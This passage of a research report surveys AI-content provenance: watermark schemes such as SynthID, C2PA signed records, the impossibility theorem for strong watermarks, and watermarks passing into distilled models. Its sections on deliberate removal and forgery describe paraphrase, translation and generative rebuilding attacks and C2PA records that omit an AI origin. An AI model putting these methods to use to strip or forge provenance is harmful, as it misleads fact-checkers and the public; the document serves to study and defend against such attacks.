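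The z formula is an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) avoids it by assigning each word's green status independently, which allows an exact test. An exact false-alarm rate is useful when a detector might be used to accuse a student of cheating.

### Why a lost signal does not come back

Let M stand for whether a file was marked, Y for the file as the provider released it, and Z for the file after a hand-over. If the person or software handling the file has only Y to work from, the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, gives

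I(M; Z) ≤ I(M; Y)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. In words, processing cannot make marked and unmarked content easier to tell apart. This holds at every later hand-over, so the information cannot increase along the way.

The inequality limits the best possible detector, but a processing step can still help a weaker one. For example, straightening a tilted picture may help a detector that handles rotation poorly, because the tilted picture still contained the signal. But once the signal is gone from a copy, no detector can recover it from that copy.

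Provenance information lost from a copy can be recovered only from an outside record, such as the provider's log or a fingerprint registry. That record is kept separately, so damage to the copy doesn't affect it. The copy still has to contain enough information to find the right entry. Identifying one file among a million takes only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, whereas a full signed record is far larger. An ID in a watermark is enough, as long as somebody keeps the registry running.

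A new label doesn't necessarily restore lost information. When a Chinese platform labels a picture because the user declared it synthetic, the label draws on a record from outside the picture, but a label based on the platform's own analysis of the pixels only makes existing evidence easier for people to see.

### The impossibility theorem

The hand-overs discussed so far involved carelessness rather than deliberate attacks. The European Commission expects marks to withstand attacks too, as far as technically feasible, but there is a mathematical limit on how well they can.

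*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks, which survive a specified set of changes, from strong ones, which no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without seriously reducing quality. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

One assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still as good a response to the original request. The other is that small random changes preserve quality with at least some minimum probability, and that long sequences of them can turn any acceptable answer into any other. The result must also eventually stop depending on the starting answer, a property called mixing.

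Under these conditions, an efficient attacker can obtain an unmarked answer of at least equal quality without the secret key or a model as capable as the one that produced the text. The attack works because a detector with few false alarms must treat most acceptable answers as unmarked. Once the altered answer is independent of the key (in the terms of the data-processing inequality, their mutual information has fallen to zero), the detector is no more likely to flag it than to flag any other unmarked text.

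The basic version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the detector's false-alarm rate, so the attacker succeeds about 45% of the time when ε = 10%. Zhang and colleagues also prove a version with a broader mixing assumption, in which the rate approaches 90%. The theorem doesn't give a fixed amount of work for the attack, because that depends on how quickly the mixing happens.

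The result doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues consider useful for tracing exact copies and for keeping AI text out of training data. Weak watermarks are designed to withstand most of the changes in the EU code's robustness list, such as recompression and cropping. The theorem also doesn't apply when a request has only one good answer, but then there is no room for a watermark either.

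For provenance, the most important gap is that the attacker is guaranteed an answer of equal quality, but not one with the same meaning. A student who needs an essay may accept a different one that would get the same grade, but someone who wants to spread a particular picture of a flooded station may not accept a substitute.

The main reply, *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025), disputes the assumptions. It reports tests in which watermarked texts were altered many times and language models were asked which of two starting texts each one came from. The models answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, with up to 1,000 alterations per text. The paper concludes that mixing, the gradual loss of any trace of the starting text, is too slow to matter in practice. Automated judges of quality were also unreliable, and the best scored 77% on a standard accuracy measure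 when compared with human ratings. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time on average, but only about 10% once human reviewers had excluded texts that had got worse.

They also doubt that small changes can connect all good answers. For example, it is hard to turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* one phrase at a time without passing through a muddled story that nobody would accept.

The tracing test is weaker evidence than its perfect score suggests. A text can lose its watermark long before its subject becomes unrecognisable, so removal doesn't require complete mixing. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' results, one attack on one watermark still had a success rate of nearly 50% after human review. Their best judge was a version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better judges could make attacks viable, and Zhang and colleagues predicted that stronger models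 would make their own assumptions easier to satisfy. The reply therefore shows only that removal was difficult with the tools of early 2025.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that a perfect judge of quality cannot exist for computer programs, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it does what the request asked. The theorem's assumption, as stated, therefore fails for code. But an attacker may only need a program that passes a reasonable set of tests.

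Researchers have also proved that some watermarks resist removal if the attacker is assumed to be restricted. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) does this for image watermarks. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers attackers without such restrictions.

### What a missing mark means

Survival rates also determine what a reader can infer from an unmarked picture. Suppose that half of all images are AI-made, that no genuine image has an AI mark, and that a share m of the AI images arrive with their mark intact. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unmarked image is AI-made is

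(1 − m) / (2 − m)

If 30% of AI images arrive marked, the probability that an unmarked image is AI-generated is 0.7/1.7, or 0.41, only slightly below the initial 0.5. If 95% arrive marked, the probability is 0.05, and the absence of a mark is good evidence that the image is genuine. If every AI image is marked at the source and each of five hand-overs preserves 90% of the marks, m is 0.59 and the probability is 0.29.

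A fact-checker should be more cautious than these figures suggest, because people who want to deceive have the strongest reason to avoid marks. Even if 95% of all AI images arrive marked, perhaps only 10% of deceptive ones do. In that case, if an image is equally likely to be a deceptive AI image or a genuine one before the fact-checker looks for a mark, finding no mark leaves a 0.47 probability that it is AI-made.

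Readers may still treat unlabelled content as genuine. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that laws like the AI Act generally leave human-made content unmarked, and suggests that labelling both human-made and AI-generated content could reduce the ambiguity. Nobody has yet established whether a "human-made" label would make people trust unlabelled content less.

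When cameras attach signed records to photographs, a missing record can be evidence that an image is AI-made, but the evidence is strong only if most genuine photographs arrive with a valid record. If half of the images are AI-made, none of those has a valid camera record, and 10% of genuine photographs do, an image without one is AI-made with probability 0.53. The probability rises to 0.91 if 90% of genuine photographs have a record.

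Economists have a well-known argument that those who hold information will disclose it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets it out for companies. The firm with the best news discloses it, so investors assume that silent firms have worse news. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose too, and so on until every firm has disclosed. But the argument works only if the audience knows that the sender has the information and if disclosure costs nothing, as Duke University's lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025) state explicitly.

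Neither condition holds reliably for provenance. A photographer with an old camera has no signed record, and a newsroom may have received a picture after someone else stripped its record. Disclosure can also expose a photographer's location. Honest senders may therefore stay silent, so a recipient can't infer from silence that a sender is dishonest.

People also infer less from silence than the theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silent senders.

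Creators who disclose their use of AI lose revenue if viewers value labelled work less. Suppose a label costs a creator 20% of revenue, while being caught without one costs 50%. Concealing AI use is then more profitable whenever the platform catches fewer than 40% of offenders, and each mark lost before content reaches the platform makes such a low detection rate more likely. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) studies this choice in a more complete model, with creators who differ in ability and a platform that sets the penalty. In the model, mandatory disclosure is the platform's best policy only when AI content has intermediate value and an intermediate cost advantage. As AI improves, the platform's most profitable approach moves from strict deterrence to partial screening and finally to deregulation. If the model is right, platforms' commercial interest in enforcing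 labels will weaken as synthetic content becomes harder to recognise.

### Traceability and liability

Food economists have studied the related question of when a company gains from knowing where its goods came from. *Traceability, Liability and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Sumner and Pouliot, 2006) models a chain of farms, marketers (the firms between farm and consumer) and consumers. Investigators can trace contaminated food to the marketer with probability Tₘ, and from there to the farm with probability T_f. The chance of reaching the farm is Tₘ × T_f, the same kind of product as in the survival formula.

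Suppose a farm's mistake causes $1,000 of harm, with Tₘ = 0.9 and T_f = 0.5. On average, the farm pays $450. The marketer also pays $450, because it is liable whenever the harm can be traced to it but not to the farm. The consumer bears the remaining $100. If better records raise T_f to 0.9, the farm's share rises to $810 and the marketer's falls to $90.

Marketers therefore have a reason to demand records from their suppliers, and farms that expect to pay have a reason to take more care. Better tracing from consumer to marketer makes both groups more careful, but in this model better tracing from marketer to farm changes only how careful farms are, because its only effect on marketers is to relieve them of liability for other people's mistakes.

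The number of firms also matters, because consumers in the model can't tell one firm's safety from another's and pay according to the industry average. A firm that improves its own safety shares the resulting price rise with all its competitors, so with many firms the price rise gives it almost no incentive to improve. But a shared reputation can also be a reason to trace. Pouliot and Sumner (2013), in *Traceability, recalls, industry reputation and product safety*, show that tracing protects an industry by keeping recalls small, because authorities that can't find the source may have to warn consumers about every supplier.

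Unlike the food marketer, a social media platform in the EU isn't liable under the AI Act when content can't be traced back beyond it, so it has no liability to avoid by identifying an earlier source. A company that sells a chatbot built on somebody else's model is closer to the marketer, because it is responsible for the marking and so has a reason to demand evidence from the model's developer.

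Some of the food model's assumptions favor traceability, including that tracing is free and that victims receive full compensation once investigators find the source. But lawsuits are rare. Sumner and Pouliot cite an estimate of less than one per 100,000 food-borne illnesses. Even a perfect record does little if the supplier doesn't have to pay for the harm. A supplier's incentive also depends on how accurate inspections are and how much of the cost of failure it has to pay, according to *Do Inspection and Traceability Provide Incentives for Food Safety?* (2006).

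The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service studied three food sectors and found that companies had developed their own ways of dealing with costly market failures. It thought they were probably doing too little to trace contaminated food after people had bought and eaten it, because much of the benefit goes to the public rather than to the firms that keep the records. A fact-checker who finds the railway station picture after its last repost faces much the same problem.

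## Experiments on marked content

A mark can fail in three ways. An edit can destroy it. Someone can forge it by attaching it to content it doesn't describe or by altering a signed record undetected. Or it can be true but misleading, as when a valid record lists a person's edits to a picture but omits that AI generated the picture. Most experiments measure only loss from editing, and the results differ greatly between pictures and text.

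### How a content credential works

When the provider's system generates the picture of the flooded railway station, its software writes statements about the file, called assertions. They might give the time, the name of the tool and the fact that AI produced the image. One assertion contains a hash, a number that the software computes from the file's bytes. Changing a single byte changes the hash. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the software then bundles the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key. The signature therefore ties the assertions to this exact file.

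Anyone who receives the picture can open it in a validator, a program that recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks up whether the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted ones. A successful check shows that a known tool made the statements and that nobody has changed them or the picture since. The statements can still be false, as the World Privacy Forum's 2025 independent review, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, points out.

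If the designer crops the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor checks the picture's existing record and copies it into a new one as an "ingredient", along with the result of the check. The editor adds an assertion about the crop, hashes the new file and signs with its own key. A collage has several ingredients, each with its own history, so its record branches.

But the cropped file doesn't contain the original pixels, and C2PA acknowledges that nobody can later verify an ingredient the way they can verify the file itself. A reader can confirm that the provider signed a statement about some picture, but must trust the designer's editor that the crop came from that picture. This resembles a one-step rule with copies of earlier provenance records attached.

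Records can also have gaps. Suppose the designer crops the picture in an old program that ignores content credentials, and the news site then signs the result with a newer program. C2PA holds that the new signer implicitly vouches for the unrecorded crop. The record passes validation even though it omits the crop.

The reader's screenshot has no record, but a validator may still be able to fetch the original record from storage through a soft binding, the watermark or fingerprint link described earlier. The hash in that record won't match the screenshot, so the soft binding is the only evidence that the two belong together, and both watermarks and fingerprints can produce wrong matches. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail with each record so that a person can compare the pictures.

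### How SynthID marks pictures and text

SynthID is Google's family of watermarks. According to IPTC, OpenAI has announced that it will also use SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images, which Google had by then applied to more than ten billion images and video frames.

The watermarking system consists of two neural networks. The encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and the decoder scores how likely a picture is to be marked. The developers train them together. The encoder marks a picture, software distorts it at random, for example by compressing or rotating it, and the decoder has to distinguish it from unmarked pictures with similar distortions. The training rewards correct answers but limits how visible the changes may be. The decoder also learns to read a payload, a string of bits that can hold an ID. A more visible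 mark can survive more damage and hold more bits, so the developers have to balance invisibility, durability and capacity.

They then test the decoder on unmarked pictures and set the score at which it reports a mark. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a platform that scanned a million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 1,000.

Since the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use one mark for many image generators. But someone who runs an open-weight model themselves can skip the marking step. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but pictures already in circulation keep their old marks, including any weaknesses from the encoder that made them.

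SynthID-Text watermarks text as the language model generates it. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) describes the method as a tournament. The model samples several candidates for the next token with their usual probabilities. Each candidate gets a score based on a secret key and the preceding tokens. In the simplest version, the score is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The candidates compete in pairs, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. The winners compete in further rounds, with new scores each time, until one token remains.

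In unmarked text, the scores average about 0.5. When two different tokens are paired, both score 0 a quarter of the time, and otherwise the winner has a score of 1, so marked text can average up to 0.75. The detector recomputes the scores with the key and averages them over the whole passage. The tournament has no effect when all the candidates are the same token, so SynthID-Text, like the green-list method, leaves little trace in predictable text.

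### Pictures after ordinary edits

Content credentials need little testing of this kind, since any re-encoding invalidates them. Gowal and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on watermarks, using 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of change, including compression, rotation, colour filters and overlaid text. They compared SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies, with five other methods, two of which they tested in two versions each. They set each detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the most severe version of every change.

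The table gives the share of marked pictures that a selection of the detectors found. "Combinations" are several changes applied to the same picture.

| Watermark | All changes, random strength | Combinations, random strength | Combinations, greatest strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| WAM (Meta) | 91% | 96% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | 89% | 85% | 31% |
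| TrustMark-Q (Adobe) | 79% | 65% | 21% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 50% | 27% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 70% | 23% | 7% |

All of these watermarks were almost perfectly detectable in unedited pictures, so a test without edits would have shown little difference between them. StegaStamp survived compression and noise almost perfectly but failed after most spatial changes, such as rotation. It also left the most visible artefacts.

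TrustMark's result matters because IPTC describes how TrustMark, which has an open specification, could serve as a public signpost of the kind the EU code lists. If the signpost disappears before the mark it points to, the validator may be unable to select the right detector. But a signpost needs fewer bits than a full ID, so developers could probably make it more durable than the version in this test.

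These results come from SynthID's own developers, who chose which changes to test and trained their system to withstand changes of that kind. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the comparison because Google doesn't publish the encoder or decoder.

Detecting a mark is also easier than reading its ID. After the most severe combinations, SynthID-O's decoder found 98% of the marks but got only 89% of the bits right. Its payload has 136 bits, so about 14 were wrong on average. A fact-checker might learn that a picture is AI-made but be unable to retrieve its record. Error-correcting codes can repair some of this damage, but they use bits that could otherwise hold information. The EU's minimum mark is the easier case because it only has to convey that AI made or altered the content.

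Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, ran a smaller test on Pixel Seal, a Meta watermark with a 256-bit payload. They marked 500 AI-generated pictures and made three altered copies of each: one with JPEG compression at quality 80, one cropped by 10% and enlarged again, and one that simulated a screenshot. The detector reported a mark if it read more than 75% of the bits correctly. It reported one in all 1,500 copies, and read about 90% of the bits correctly in even the worst copy. It reported no marks in the 500 unmarked pictures, but that sample can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, several times the rate in the SynthID test.

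Gowal and colleagues note that research on audio and video watermarks is sparse. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) examined marks in text, audio, images and video, but on a small scale, with only five prompts for text. These experiments therefore give no detection rate for audio or video that can be compared with the rates for images.

### Text after paraphrase and translation

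Text watermarks are much more fragile. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) compared 11 of them, including an open-source version of SynthID-Text and the paper's own method, DEW. Each of three runs produced 500 marked and 500 unmarked passages of 200 tokens. GPT-4o mini then paraphrased the marked passages or translated them into German or French. The table shows how many marked passages four of the methods detected, with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on unedited English text.

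| Watermark | Unedited | Paraphrased | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Green list | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| ATW | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| DEW, stronger setting | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

After translation, SynthID-Text's detector flagged watermarked text about as often as it flagged unmarked text. Allowing 5% false positives raised the detection rate to 61% for paraphrases, but only to 6% for German translations, which is little better than chance.

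DEW does better because it gives similar scores to words with similar meanings, including across languages, so a synonym or translation tends to keep part of the signal. ATW uses the meaning of the preceding text but doesn't deliberately give related candidate words similar scores, and its signal disappeared in translation.

The figures for altered text depend on thresholds that Schäfer and colleagues set on unmarked English. Unmarked German or French might trigger the detectors more or less often, so DEW's 52% may come with a false-positive rate other than 1%. DEW also affected quality. When a language model compared marked and unmarked passages, it chose the unmarked ones more often, by 11 percentage points at the stronger setting. SynthID-Text showed almost no difference.

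This comparison matters for the EU code because its signatories undertake to make their marks withstand paraphrasing and repeated translation as far as technically feasible. DEW suggests that marks can survive translation much better, but a provider could reply that it reduces quality too much. The passages were also close to the shortest free-form text that needs a mark under the code. Marks should survive better in longer text, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* reports that detection recovers somewhat with length after both paraphrasing and translation into Chinese and back.

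In other tests, too, paraphrasing made watermarks much harder to detect. *VOW* (2026) used 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts and found that paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna harmed detection far more than replacing words with synonyms. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) tested 10 watermarks against 12 types of attack. According to the summary in Tamim and Khan's *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%, and a single rewrite by ChatGPT brought every method's rate below 30%.

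Tamim and Khan's own results look even worse. Their SynthID-Text detector recognised only 6 of 30 marked passages before any editing, and paraphrasing removed the mark in 58 of 59 attempts. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human-written texts (5.4%) as AI-generated. They conclude that none of the three watermarks they tested meets more than two of the five criteria that US federal courts use for scientific evidence.

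The low detection rate before editing is probably due more to the detector's settings than to the watermark. Tamim and Khan used a fixed threshold with an "uncertain" zone around it, and 80% of the unedited marked passages fell into that zone and counted as misses. Schäfer and colleagues, who fitted the threshold to their data, detected 99.9%. All 59 paraphrasing attempts are rewrites of the six passages that the detector had recognised, so they are not independent. The false positives are more worrying, because a student or journalist could be accused over text that a person wrote and software only rephrased.

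### Several changes in a row

Real content goes through several hand-overs, but few experiments apply changes in sequence. Exceptions include the combinations in the SynthID-Image test and Nemecek and colleagues' simulated screenshot, which shrinks the picture, compresses it and enlarges it again.

If each of five hand-overs did as much damage as the most severe combinations in the SynthID-Image test, and the losses were independent, the mark would survive all five about 91% of the time (0.98⁵, using the unrounded rate). But the losses are unlikely to be independent. The true figure could be lower, because a mark that barely survives one round of compression enters the next already weakened, or higher, because compressing a picture again at the same setting may do little further harm.

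*Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested watermarked text that was translated, then paraphrased, then translated back into the original language. The study covered four watermarks, not including SynthID, in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian, with 100 texts per attack.

Detection is measured as the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Translation alone reduced the green-list method to 0.55 in its worst language pair. A variant with one fixed green list fell to 0.57. X-SIR, which groups words of similar meaning across languages, held up better but still lost much of its signal, especially with Chinese and Arabic.

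With X-SIR, the order of the steps also mattered. Translating the text back into its original language made the mark easier to detect again, because the signal had survived in a form that the detector had trouble picking up. Al Ghanim and colleagues therefore suggest translating foreign-language text into English before running the detector.

A single survival rate for "translation" would therefore be misleading, because the effect depends on the languages and on what happens to the text afterwards. None of these experiments tests a complete pipeline, in which a file goes from the provider through a designer's software and a news site's publishing system to two platforms and a screenshot, with each company using its own tools.

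### Deliberate removal and forgery

Deliberate attacks remove marks more effectively than ordinary editing does. Nemecek and colleagues describe a 2024 competition in which the winning system rebuilt pictures with generative models, removing several kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high. Gowal and colleagues made SynthID-Image resistant to weak, readily available versions of this attack, but their benchmark of 30 changes covers only everyday edits. They consider perfect security impossible, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem in the previous section, and aim to make attacks expensive.

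Their defence relies partly on restricting access to the detector, for example by limiting how many pictures a user can check per second. The EU code, by contrast, is meant to let outsiders find and query the right detector, though each answer can also help an attacker. IPTC warns of a related problem with open watermarks such as TrustMark: anyone can study the specification, so the watermark can prevent accidental loss of a record but not deliberate removal.

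A forger may instead want to put a false AI mark on a genuine photograph, which could discredit real evidence of a flood or a crime. SynthID-Image adapts its pattern to each picture, so a mark copied from one should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues also propose accepting a mark only if the picture matches a fingerprint in the provider's database. This would make forgery harder, but storing fingerprints costs money, and a provider that deleted old ones could no longer confirm genuine marks.

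For text, Tamim and Khan cite researchers who removed and forged the marks used by SynthID-Text and two green-list methods. A detected mark can also be unintentional, because a model trained on marked text may reproduce traces of it.

### Weaknesses in the C2PA standard

The cryptographic signatures on content credentials are much harder to forge than a statistical watermark, but the rules around them have been weaker. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examines version 2.2 of the C2PA standard, several validators and an early version of the programme that certifies products. It also presents the first formal analysis of the standard's core protocols, using mathematical methods to search for sequences of messages that break a security goal.

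A validator needs to know when someone signed a record, because certificates expire and their owners may have to revoke them after a theft. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the signing software and the validator could fail to agree on the trusted timestamp, which lets an attacker alter it. The revocation rules were also inadequate, because validators that followed the standard accepted records signed with certificates already known to be compromised. This undermines every other guarantee. The later section on fraud cases describes a real incident with a camera maker's certificates.

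A record inside a file can't contain a hash of itself, so the standard allows software to exclude a range of bytes from the hash. Golaszewski and colleagues showed that this exclusion makes undetectable alterations possible. Validators also gave inconsistent results, so a file might pass in one and fail in another. They write that the certification programme approved products without technical review or defined requirements.

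They conclude that C2PA does not yet offer the guarantees needed for reliable deployment. IPTC was more confident in July 2026, writing that recent versions had addressed the problems in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps, and that the certification programme vets products before they join the trust list.

Both accounts may be partly right, because they describe different versions. C2PA adopted some of Golaszewski and colleagues' proposals in version 2.3, as did Google in its Pixel 10 Pro phone, and the standard has since reached version 2.4. But some faults may remain, and IPTC promotes the technology. A news organisation that relies on these records would need a fresh analysis of the current version and of the validator it uses.

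### Valid records that hide an AI origin

Even flawless signatures would not prevent misleading provenance records. Nemecek and colleagues showed this in March 2026 by giving watermarked AI pictures new records that presented them as human-edited. They did this without breaking any cryptography, by leaving out the AI origin, which C2PA doesn't require signers to state.

The researchers uploaded one of these pictures to Content Credentials Verify, a public validator. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when it carried an honest record, but with the misleading record it showed a human edit and did not mention AI. The only warning was about their own certificate, which wasn't on the trust list. The site didn't check the watermark, which was still intact in the pixels.

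Nemecek and colleagues propose a joint check to find such contradictions. Software would look for a valid record and an AI watermark, then compare the two. There are four basic states, depending on which of the two are present, and the state with both divides into agreement and contradiction. The table shows how their 3,500 test images were distributed across these states.

| | No watermark detected | AI watermark detected |
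|---|---|---|
| **No valid record** | No information: 500 images | Watermark is the only evidence: 500 images |
| **Valid record** | Record is the only evidence: no images | Record discloses AI: 500 images; record omits AI: 2,000 images |

The 2,000 contradictory images included the 1,500 compressed, cropped and screenshot copies described above. The joint check classified every image correctly.

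This 100% accuracy comes from a narrow test. All the images derive from the same 500 pictures, and the researchers tested only one strong watermark, whose detector they controlled. Ordinary editing could erase a weaker watermark, which would be the only evidence that the record is false, and the joint check would then accept the picture. A real validator would also have to know which of many companies' detectors to run. The test included no unwatermarked pictures with a valid record, so it doesn't show how often the check would wrongly flag a photographer's genuine signed work.

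A contradiction also doesn't show which signal is wrong. If a forger added an AI watermark to a real photograph and then signed the result as a human edit, the joint check would label the photograph a fake. An honest newsroom could also cause a contradiction if it didn't know a picture was AI-generated and followed IPTC's advice to strip old records and attach a new one. The new record would omit the picture's AI origin, but the watermark would remain. In such cases, the joint check is better used as a reason for a person to investigate than as an automatic verdict.

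Nemecek and colleagues suggest catching the problem earlier by requiring editing software to check for an existing watermark before it signs a new record. Measure 1.2 of the EU code covers only metadata and doesn't require this check, so a signatory's editing software could comply with it and still sign a record that contradicts the watermark in the pixels.

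## Experiments on models trained from other models

When the second developer trains a model on the chatbot's answers, anyone who downloads the new model gets only its weights, which contain no text to run a detector on. But if the answers were watermarked, training on them can change the weights in ways that a tester can measure. Researchers call this effect radioactivity.

### How marked text changes a model

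Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether a model trained on another model's watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark. They mainly used the green-list watermark, which favours a set of tokens that depends on the preceding tokens. A student model that trains on many marked answers therefore learns a slight preference for certain words after certain others.

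The preference is far too weak to show in one answer. Suppose the student picks green tokens 25.5% of the time, where chance would give 25%. A 200-token answer would then contain one extra green token on average, with a standard deviation of 6. In 225,000 tokens, the average excess would be 1,125, with a standard deviation of 205. That gives a z-score of about 5.5, which chance alone would produce about once in 46 million tests.

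The tester also needs to examine the right word sequences, because training on marked text biases the student's word choices only after sequences that appeared in that text. A tester with the weights can feed the teacher's marked text into the student and record its top-ranked token at each position. A tester who can only query the student through an API, such as a paid online interface, has to ask it the kind of questions the teacher answered and then count only the words that follow sequences found in known marked text.

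In the main experiment, a Llama 2 chat model generated 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. Sander and colleagues then fine-tuned an older Llama model on six mixtures, with 0% to 100% of the text marked. The table shows how small a share of marked text they could detect. The p-value is the probability that a model with no marked training text would score at least as high.

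| Access to the student | Tester holds the teacher's text that the student trained on | Tester has only other text from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% marked: p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ |
| API only | 1% marked: p below 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ |

The right-hand column is more realistic because a data firm can collect answers through many accounts, so the provider can't tell which of its millions of answers the firm took. Even so, 5,000 marked pairs among 100,000 were enough for a tester with access to the trained model's weights to detect the marked data.

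However, these pairs averaged only about 140 tokens, and the EU code lets providers leave free-form answers of that length unmarked.

The test must also avoid counting repeated tokens as new evidence. A student may copy a green token from the prompt or repeat a phrase many times. When Sander and colleagues counted such tokens in the API test, models that had never seen marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would be overwhelming but false evidence that their developers had trained on it. After they excluded the duplicates, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should give for such models.

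The provider's choice of watermark affects how well a trace passes into a student. With fully marked training text and API access, the p-value was around 10⁻⁴⁴ when each green list depended on one preceding token, but only about 0.04 when it depended on four. Longer sequences repeat less often in the training data, so the student has fewer chances to learn them.

### Newer detectors

Later work has extended these results to watermarks that companies use today. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a student model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning written by a model with 14 billion. All three watermarks tested, including SynthID-Text, left a clear trace in the student. Watermarked training text improved the student's mathematics about as much as unmarked text did, so a developer wouldn't notice the watermark from the student's performance. But detecting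 the trace required both the student's weights and its training text, which is the easiest of the four situations in the table.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, designed a detector for the harder case in which the tester has only API access and doesn't know the training text. They note that Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026, so the method could soon be useful in practice.

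The tester collects answers from the suspect model, then generates answers from the teacher model under its real watermark key and under 999 decoy keys. For each set of answers, the tester calculates the direction in which a small reference model's weights would have to change to make that text more likely. After removing the directions that unmarked models have in common, the tester ranks the keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's. If the suspect never trained on marked text, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

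For each of three watermark settings, Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models, using 24 starting models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their method detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The 2024 API test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students their method missed had failed to learn the mathematics, which matters less because a developer gains little from such a model.

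These students had been trained entirely on marked text. In the three-token setting, the new method did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training text was marked. Once the share reached 75%, it detected over 90% of students at a 1% false-positive rate. The 2024 experiment detected a 10% share through an API, but its student was trained on far more text and its watermark depended on two preceding tokens. Lawmakers therefore couldn't derive a single "detectable share" from these studies.

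Detection also depends on the subject the tester asks about. In one experiment, the method detected all 100 student models when it used problems from the same mathematical collection as their training data, again at a 1% false-positive rate. It detected 14% with simple school problems and 1% with general chat, the same as chance. A negative result therefore applies only to the subject tested.

Data owners can plant other kinds of signals. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, added plausible passages about an invented entity and found that models memorised its attributes. Such passages are harder to filter out than odd strings of characters, but they add falsehoods to somebody's training data. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) instead lightly edits existing text. Its test works through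 an API, has a guaranteed limit on false positives, and detected fine-tuning on marked datasets in four base models.

Watermarked images can be radioactive too. *SERUM* (2026) describes a watermark for image generators and tests it by training other generators on the marked pictures. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate ranged from 52% to 97%, depending on the student and the training method. The highest rate was for a student from a different model family. A generator trained on many pictures like the one of the flooded station could therefore produce pictures that set off the first provider's detector.

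### Students that write with their teacher's watermark

Most radioactivity tests for text need hundreds of thousands of tokens, but an ordinary detector can find the watermark in a single passage if the student model has learned it well enough.

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained a model to reproduce another model's watermark. They had a Llama 2 model write 640,000 watermarked passages, then trained a second copy, the student, on them. When each green list depended on one preceding token, the student's 200-token passages had a median p-value of about 10⁻⁶, even though no watermarking software ran while it generated them. With two preceding tokens, the median was 0.1, so most passages would have escaped detection. More training improved the two-token result, but the student learned that watermark much more slowly.

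The first draft of the EU code asked for a mark built into open weights. Gu and colleagues tested a possible way to do this, but their marked models lost the watermark when fine-tuned further on ordinary text. A developer who adapted such a model to customer service could remove the mark without meaning to. The result supports the technical objection in the draft's glossary, although it comes from 2023 and doesn't show that every later design would fail the same way.

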